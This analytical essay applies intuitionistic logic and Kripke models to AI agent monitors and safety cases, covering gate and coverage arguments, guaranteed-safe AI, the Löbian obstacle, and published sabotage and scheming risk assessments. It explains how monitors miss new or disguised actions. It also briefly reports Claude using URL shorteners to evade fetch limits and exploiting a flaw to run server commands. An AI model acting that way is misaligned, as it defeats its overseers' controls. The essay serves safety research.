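We can compare these verdicts with intuitionistic logic by treating each finite sequence of events as a stage in a Kripke model. Let V mean "the agent has deleted a backup". Once V holds, it holds at every later stage.

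The formula ¬V holds at a stage exactly when no continuation contains a deletion, which is also when a monitor with the same model can confirm that the agent never deletes a backup. At the start neither V nor ¬V holds, so V ∨ ¬V fails.

If any event can follow any other, ¬¬V holds from the start, because a deletion is always possible. ¬V can become true only if something, such as a restriction on the agent's account, rules out the continuations that contain a deletion. Intuitionistically, ∀x¬C(x) likewise requires a reason that covers actions nobody has seen yet.

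Monitors do not follow intuitionistic logic in every respect, though. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) point out in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that "?" is the absence of a truth value, not a third one. They also show that a monitor can confirm an "or" statement before it can confirm either half. For example, it can confirm "the agent deletes a backup at some point or never does" before the first event, because every complete sequence either contains a deletion or does not. The monitor applies classical logic to complete sequences, even though it has observed only the beginning of one.

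Patrick Maier took the other approach in 2004 with an intuitionistic version of linear temporal logic, a standard language for such properties. His version applies to finite sequences as well as infinite ones.

### Events outside the alphabet

A monitor needs a next state for every event in its alphabet. Suppose the firm wants to ensure that the agent sends nothing outside the firm after reading a client file. In June, a three-state monitor is enough.

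| State | After "read a client file" | After "send an outside email" |
|---|---|---|
| No file read | File read | No file read |
| File read | File read | Violation |
| Violation | Violation | Violation |

In July the firm connects the calendar. The agent reads a client file, copies it into a meeting description and invites someone outside the firm. The table has no column for invitations, so it does not determine the next state. The programmers must decide what the monitor should do with an unknown event.

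| Response | An invitation to a colleague | An invitation that leaks a file | What "no violation" means afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse it | blocked | blocked | the agent has kept the rule |
| Allow it | sent | sent, with no alarm | no event in the old alphabet has broken the rule |
| Ask for a new proof | delayed | blocked if the engineers classify it correctly | the agent has kept the rule, if the new proof is right |

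Refusing unknown events works only if the monitor detects them before they take effect. Refusal then keeps the agent's effective list of actions fixed, as a frozen registry would, so the firm can keep using classical logic to reason about that list. But if an unknown event is a call to a recovery tool, blocking it may prevent the firm from restoring lost records.

A new tool can falsify a monitor's verdict that the agent will never send out a client file, but not a verdict that the agent has already sent one by email. Suppose the firm permanently removed the email tool in June, and the monitor reported that no file could leave the firm. That verdict becomes wrong if the calendar later provides another way to send files out. Bollig proves that verdicts of true and false are permanent, but the proof considers only continuations in the original alphabet. In a Kripke model with a growing domain,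 "all" also covers actions added later, so the June verdict would not have followed unless it also ruled out sending files through the calendar.

A new proof can sometimes reuse the old one. If the calendar can invite only colleagues, engineers may be able to show that an internal email could already do anything an invitation can. If they can, the opponent gains no new power, and the old strategy carries over by refinement. A payments tool can do things that no earlier tool could, so it needs its own argument.

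Some tools check the actions of language-model agents against explicit rules. AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun published in 2025, is a language for writing such rules. Each rule specifies an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. In their tests, AgentSpec prevented unsafe executions by code-writing agents in over 90 per cent of cases and added only milliseconds of delay. This is good evidence that rules work against dangers someone has anticipated. But an action that triggers no rule goes ahead, so the result is little evidence that rules work against new kinds of dangerous action.

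Refusing unknown events does not help when a new action looks like a familiar one. When Claude used URL shorteners to get around limits on its web-fetching tool, a monitor whose alphabet had a single event for fetching a web page would have classified those requests as that event. To distinguish them, the engineers would have needed to split the event into more specific ones in advance, or to check its effects as well as its name.

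## A safety argument for an AI agent checked in both logics

If a monitor blocks every action it has not approved, the firm has a short safety argument, which we can call the *gate argument*. Every action the agent executes has passed the monitor's check, and no action that passes the check causes catastrophe, so no executed action causes catastrophe. In a *coverage argument*, engineers instead sort all the agent's actions into categories and show that no category contains a catastrophic action. Both arguments are valid in classical and intuitionistic logic, but new kinds of action affect them very differently.

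### The gate argument

Let E(x) mean that the agent executes action x, S(x) that the gate has certified x as safe, and C(x) that x causes catastrophe.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∀x(E(x) → S(x)) | premise: the agent executes only certified actions |
| 2 | ∀x(S(x) → ¬C(x)) | premise: no certified action causes catastrophe |
| 3 | E(a) | assumption about an arbitrary action a |
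| 4 | S(a) | from lines 1 and 3 |
| 5 | ¬C(a) | from lines 2 and 4 |
| 6 | E(a) → ¬C(a) | from lines 3 to 5, dropping the assumption |
| 7 | ∀x(E(x) → ¬C(x)) | from line 6, because a was arbitrary |

The argument uses neither a list of actions nor the assumption that each action either is or isn't catastrophic. In a Kripke model, "all" in the premises covers actions the agent gains later, so the conclusion covers them too, and the firm doesn't have to add a line to the argument when it connects the payments system in July.

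The conclusion is weaker than the safety claim ∀x¬C(x), because the agent may still have a catastrophic action available that the gate never lets through. The weaker conclusion is enough for a firm that only wants to keep its client records.

The premises are hard to establish. If the payments system bypasses the gate in July and the agent makes an uncertified payment, line 1 was already false in June, and inspecting the June tools could not have shown this. The firm needs a reason that covers every route by which the agent could ever act, for example that its computer connects to anything else only through the gate. The incidents in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server show how easily an agent can find a route nobody planned.

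Many real gates block flagged actions instead of requiring certificates. If B(x) means that someone has flagged x as dangerous, the premises become ∀x(E(x) → ¬B(x)) and ∀x(C(x) → B(x)). The conclusion still follows in both logics, since an executed catastrophic action would be both flagged and not flagged. But the firm now has to flag every catastrophic action, including kinds it has never seen. A gate that requires certificates merely delays a harmless action of an unfamiliar kind.

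The first premise also requires that nobody ever flags an executed action, but a gate can check only that nobody has flagged it yet. If someone flags x the day after the agent executes it, the first premise is false even though the gate worked as designed. To avoid this, the firm should put dates in both premises and require that someone flags each catastrophic action before the agent can execute it.

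### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a family of systems that would support an argument like this. Each system has a *world model*, which describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a *safety specification*, which describes the acceptable effects, and a *verifier*, which produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model or a bound on the probability that it does.

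If the gate certifies an action only when it has such a proof, line 2 divides into two claims:

- If the verifier accepts a proof about x, then x meets the specification in the world model.
- If x meets the specification in the world model, then x does not cause catastrophe in the real world.

Proof checkers are reliable enough to make the first claim credible. The second depends on how well the world model covers tools and surroundings that don't exist yet. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the model to cover every potential future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the range of effects.

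If the engineers cannot predict what the calendar vendor's server will do, they can let the model include every change the server's permissions allow and have the verifier check the specification for each. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way. The argument from backups similarly allows for anything the agent's restricted account permits. Such a model can cover tools nobody has built, but it will make the gate refuse many harmless actions.

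One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply to someone who prefers a strategy with hidden assumptions, though the explicit assumptions may still be false. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the AI needs to predict the results of the plan it chooses, while the verifier needs a model that covers every plan it might approve.

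*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area, including guarantees that hold only with a stated probability. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents refine a verifiable world model as they interact with their surroundings. Such a model could eventually include the payments system, but the firm would have to recheck certificates that relied on the older model.

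The most ambitious programme, Safeguarded AI, has changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched it in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. According to ARIA, the original plan was to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable "gatekeepers". In 2025 the agency stopped the selection process for one technical area and expanded another into a general toolkit for mathematical assurance (ARIA, 2025). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now concentrates on these tools and their use in cybersecurity, in response to the rapid advance of AI. The change is therefore not evidence that the gate argument is flawed, but nobody has yet demonstrated the argument's second premise for a general-purpose agent.

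### Agents that act only on proofs

An agent could also contain its own gate. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a formal proof that its expected result is at least as good as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if the proof is invalid or missing. Since a program can check a proof, "the proof is valid or it is not" holds in intuitionistic logic too.

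Things become harder when the suggested action is to replace the agent with a new version that has a gate of the same kind. To approve the replacement, the old agent has to prove that whatever the new one proves is true. This is line 2 again, now as a statement about a proof system:

If the system proves φ, then φ is true.

If both versions use the same system, that system would have to prove this about itself. When φ is 0 = 1, this means proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this strength. The agent therefore cannot justify even an obviously harmless rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *Löbian obstacle*, after a related theorem by Martin Löb. Changing to intuitionistic logic does not help, because Gödel's theorem also applies to intuitionistic arithmetic.

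Adding the missing trust as an axiom makes the system inconsistent, and the informal version of that trust is dangerous too. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button at some point. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed, so waiting is fine. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

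Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. In the first, the agent starts with a strong proof system and moves to a slightly weaker one at each rewrite, since the stronger system can prove that the weaker one is trustworthy. But an agent that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites. The second uses an endless sequence of systems, each of which can prove the next trustworthy for statements of the form "for every time t, this mechanical check succeeds". This suits safety claims such as "the agent has not deleted the backups by time t", which have that form. It doesn't cover promises such as "the agent makes a backup at some point", which is the sort that the agent with the button kept postponing.

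In *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, Creighton (2019) interviewed the DeepMind researcher Ramana Kumar about another approach, *model polymorphism*. In this approach, the agent only has to prove that an action is safe for an arbitrary number of further steps, and the proof system has no access to the actual number. Kumar's team tried to implement this in Botworld, a test setting where they could check every detail. They built much of the necessary software, but Kumar described proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection as a massive undertaking.

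A proof for an unspecified number of steps holds whether the agent takes ten steps or ten million, but it does not necessarily cover new kinds of action. Fallenstein and Soares assume a fixed, finite set of actions, so their agent could not consider using a payments system until someone added it to the formal description.

### The coverage argument

Suppose the firm sorts the agent's actions into categories K₁ to Kₙ, such as reading files, sending email and editing the calendar.

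| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∀x(K₁(x) ∨ … ∨ Kₙ(x)) | premise: every action belongs to a listed category |
| 2 | ∀x(Kᵢ(x) → ¬C(x)), for each i from 1 to n | premises: no category contains a catastrophic action |
| 3 | K₁(a) ∨ … ∨ Kₙ(a) | from line 1, for an arbitrary action a |
| 4 | ¬C(a) | from lines 2 and 3, taking each category in turn |
| 5 | ∀x¬C(x) | from line 4, because a was arbitrary |

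Intuitionistic logic allows an argument by cases when the "or" statement is itself a premise, so every line is valid in both logics. But the firm usually supports line 1 by looking at the actions the agent has now. If the storage console arrives in July and fits none of the categories, line 1 was false in June, even though every action the agent had in June belonged to a category. Line 2 can also fail, because an old category may gain actions that behave differently from the ones the engineers tested.

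An obvious repair is to add a category called "other" for actions that belong to none of the listed ones. Classical logic then guarantees that every action has a category. Intuitionistic logic guarantees this only if membership in each listed category is settled for every action. The firm does not need this guarantee, just as it did not when it split the safety claim into registered actions and additions. If neither the listed categories nor "other" contains a catastrophic action, the safety claim follows in both logics. The firm must still show that nothing in "other" causes catastrophe, but it cannot test the actions in that category because they do not exist yet.

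### Coverage in published safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), safety engineers commonly list hazards first and then divide the argument by hazard. A checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends adding explicit "completeness claims" wherever a step assumes that the list contains every relevant case. Line 1 of the coverage argument is such a claim.

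Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is a detailed example. It considers eight pathways by which its model Claude Opus 4.6 could contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. They include deliberately doing poor safety research, planting weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, copying its own weights to an outside server and distorting the information that reaches government decision-makers. For each pathway, Anthropic estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how complicated that misbehaviour would be, then lists the factors that make success unlikely. It rates the overall risk as "very low but not negligible".

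Anthropic claims that the eight pathways, together with others that have similar risk factors and that similar safeguards address, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk. It does not claim that the list is complete, and writes that "we don't believe the space of such risks is deeply understood". Including similar pathways makes the claim more useful than a fixed list, because the same safeguards may still address a pathway nobody has thought of. But the firm, or Anthropic, would need to know whether they would.

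The report also describes changes that would cast doubt on its argument. These are three of them.

| Assumption | A change that would undermine it |
|---|---|
| Monitoring gives people a view of the model's behaviour | A deployment relevant to one of the pathways, where fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful view of that behaviour |
| New abilities do not undermine the alignment tests | An equally capable new model that does dramatically more of its reasoning outside readable text |
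| Progress is gradual | A new model with at least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning as the previous one |

This is good practice because readers then know when to stop relying on the argument. But it works only if every important change triggers one of the conditions, which is another coverage claim.

The evaluation group METR reviewed an Anthropic report that covers the same model and also uses eight pathways. METR (2026) agreed with the rating but considered several of the supporting claims weak without further work. It was confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is evidence about how people have used the model so far, but it is much weaker evidence about uses that begin later.

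Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported that Anthropic raised its rating to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the new report's argument does not directly address cybersecurity. He also rejects its claim that the threat modelling is sufficient. If developers choose eight dangers and design safeguards against them, success against those eight is weak evidence about a ninth. It would be stronger evidence if they had not considered the eight beforehand. This seems right, and it counts against treating listed pathways as representative of unlisted ones.

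### What a catastrophe would require

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro avoids listing pathways. It argues from what an AI would need in order to cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Let H mean that the model causes such harm, T that it is as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and A that it has enough awareness of its own situation. The argument is:

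1. H → (T ∧ A)
2. ¬T ∨ ¬A
3. So ¬H.

This is valid in both logics, and DeepMind could use a weaker second premise, ¬(T ∧ A). Evidence that the model cannot combine the two abilities would then be enough. Intuitionistically, that premise does not imply that a particular one of them is missing, so DeepMind would not know from it which ability to watch.

The premises are more doubtful. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers looked for counterexamples to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a faulty software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Neither incident required concealment, though only the CrowdStrike losses exceed the reviewers' $1 billion threshold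 for severe harm. Both were accidents rather than scheming, so they do not directly refute line 1, but they undermine DeepMind's supporting claim that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm.

The test results support the second premise only for a limited time. The reviewers note that developers are working to add situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth, because these make a model more useful. Failing a test shows that the AI model lacks an ability now, whereas ¬T in a Kripke model means that the AI never gains that ability. The reviewers also could not tell whether "the model" included its tools, memory and surrounding software. If it excludes them, the firm could change what the model can do without changing the model itself.

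### The objection from probability

Most real safety arguments claim that catastrophe is unlikely, not that it is impossible. A critic could therefore object that the choice between the two logics makes no difference and that the firm should simply estimate the risk. No published work seems to answer this objection for an agent whose set of actions keeps growing, so the answer here uses ordinary probability theory.

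Let r(x) be the probability that action x causes catastrophe. The firm might claim that

∀x(r(x) < ε)

or in words, that every action has a risk below ε. This still generalises over all actions, including future ones, and the firm can argue for it only through something like a gate or a list of categories. Refuting it still does not, intuitionistically, identify an action whose risk is ε or more.

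A small risk for each action is also not enough when the number of actions is unlimited. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, so a policy that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1 per cent, this guaranteed probability is about 37 per cent after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01 per cent after 10,000. To keep the total risk of an endless series below 1 per cent, the firm could limit the first action's risk to below 0.5 per cent, the next to below 0.25 per cent, and so on, halving the limit each time. Few firms could show that these limits hold for tools they have not seen.

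Probability theory also starts from a set of possible outcomes. *Events* are collections of these outcomes, and a probability measure assigns each event a number from 0 to 1. If the firm's outcomes in June describe only files and emails, "a calendar invitation leaks a client file" is not an event, so it has no probability, not even zero. Updating on evidence in the usual way cannot give it one, because updating only redistributes probability among outcomes already in the set. The theory also builds in excluded middle, since the probabilities of an event and its complement always add up to 1. Someone who assigns a probability to "the agent will at some point gain a catastrophic action" has already assumed that each possible outcome makes that statement either true or false.

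A probabilist has good answers to much of this. The simplest is to describe outcomes by their effects rather than the actions that cause them. "The client records survive the year" and its negation cover every possibility, whatever tools people invent. An engineer who accepts a definite range of effects can then use classical logic and ordinary probability throughout, and intuitionistic logic adds nothing to the calculation.

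The firm still needs evidence for the number. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help, and suggest that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is optimistic even if conditions stay the same, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would have about a 37 per cent chance of passing the test. They also warn that the result may not hold if other drivers behave differently around such cars. A firm that connects a new tool changes the conditions much more abruptly.

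Another answer is to estimate how often a new kind of action appears. A standard method, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If the agent's log contains 10,000 actions, and 20 kinds of action appear only once, the chance that the next action is of a new kind is about 0.2 per cent. The estimate is useful while the agent's tools and tasks stay the same. It fails when the firm connects the payments system, because the next action no longer comes from the same source as the ones in the log.

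The probabilist can also add a catch-all outcome. Fallenstein and Soares do this for the possibility that their agent's next step does not fit their model, and give that outcome its own probability and expected value. Suppose the firm's listed categories contribute a risk of 0.1 per cent over the year, and the agent has a 2 per cent chance of taking an unlisted kind of action. If the firm knows nothing about unlisted actions, it has to allow for all of them being catastrophic, so it can claim only that the total risk is at most 2.1 per cent. More tests of the listed categories can lower this figure by no more than 0.1 percentage points. A restriction that also applies to unlisted actions, such as an account that cannot touch the backups, could remove most of the other 2 points.
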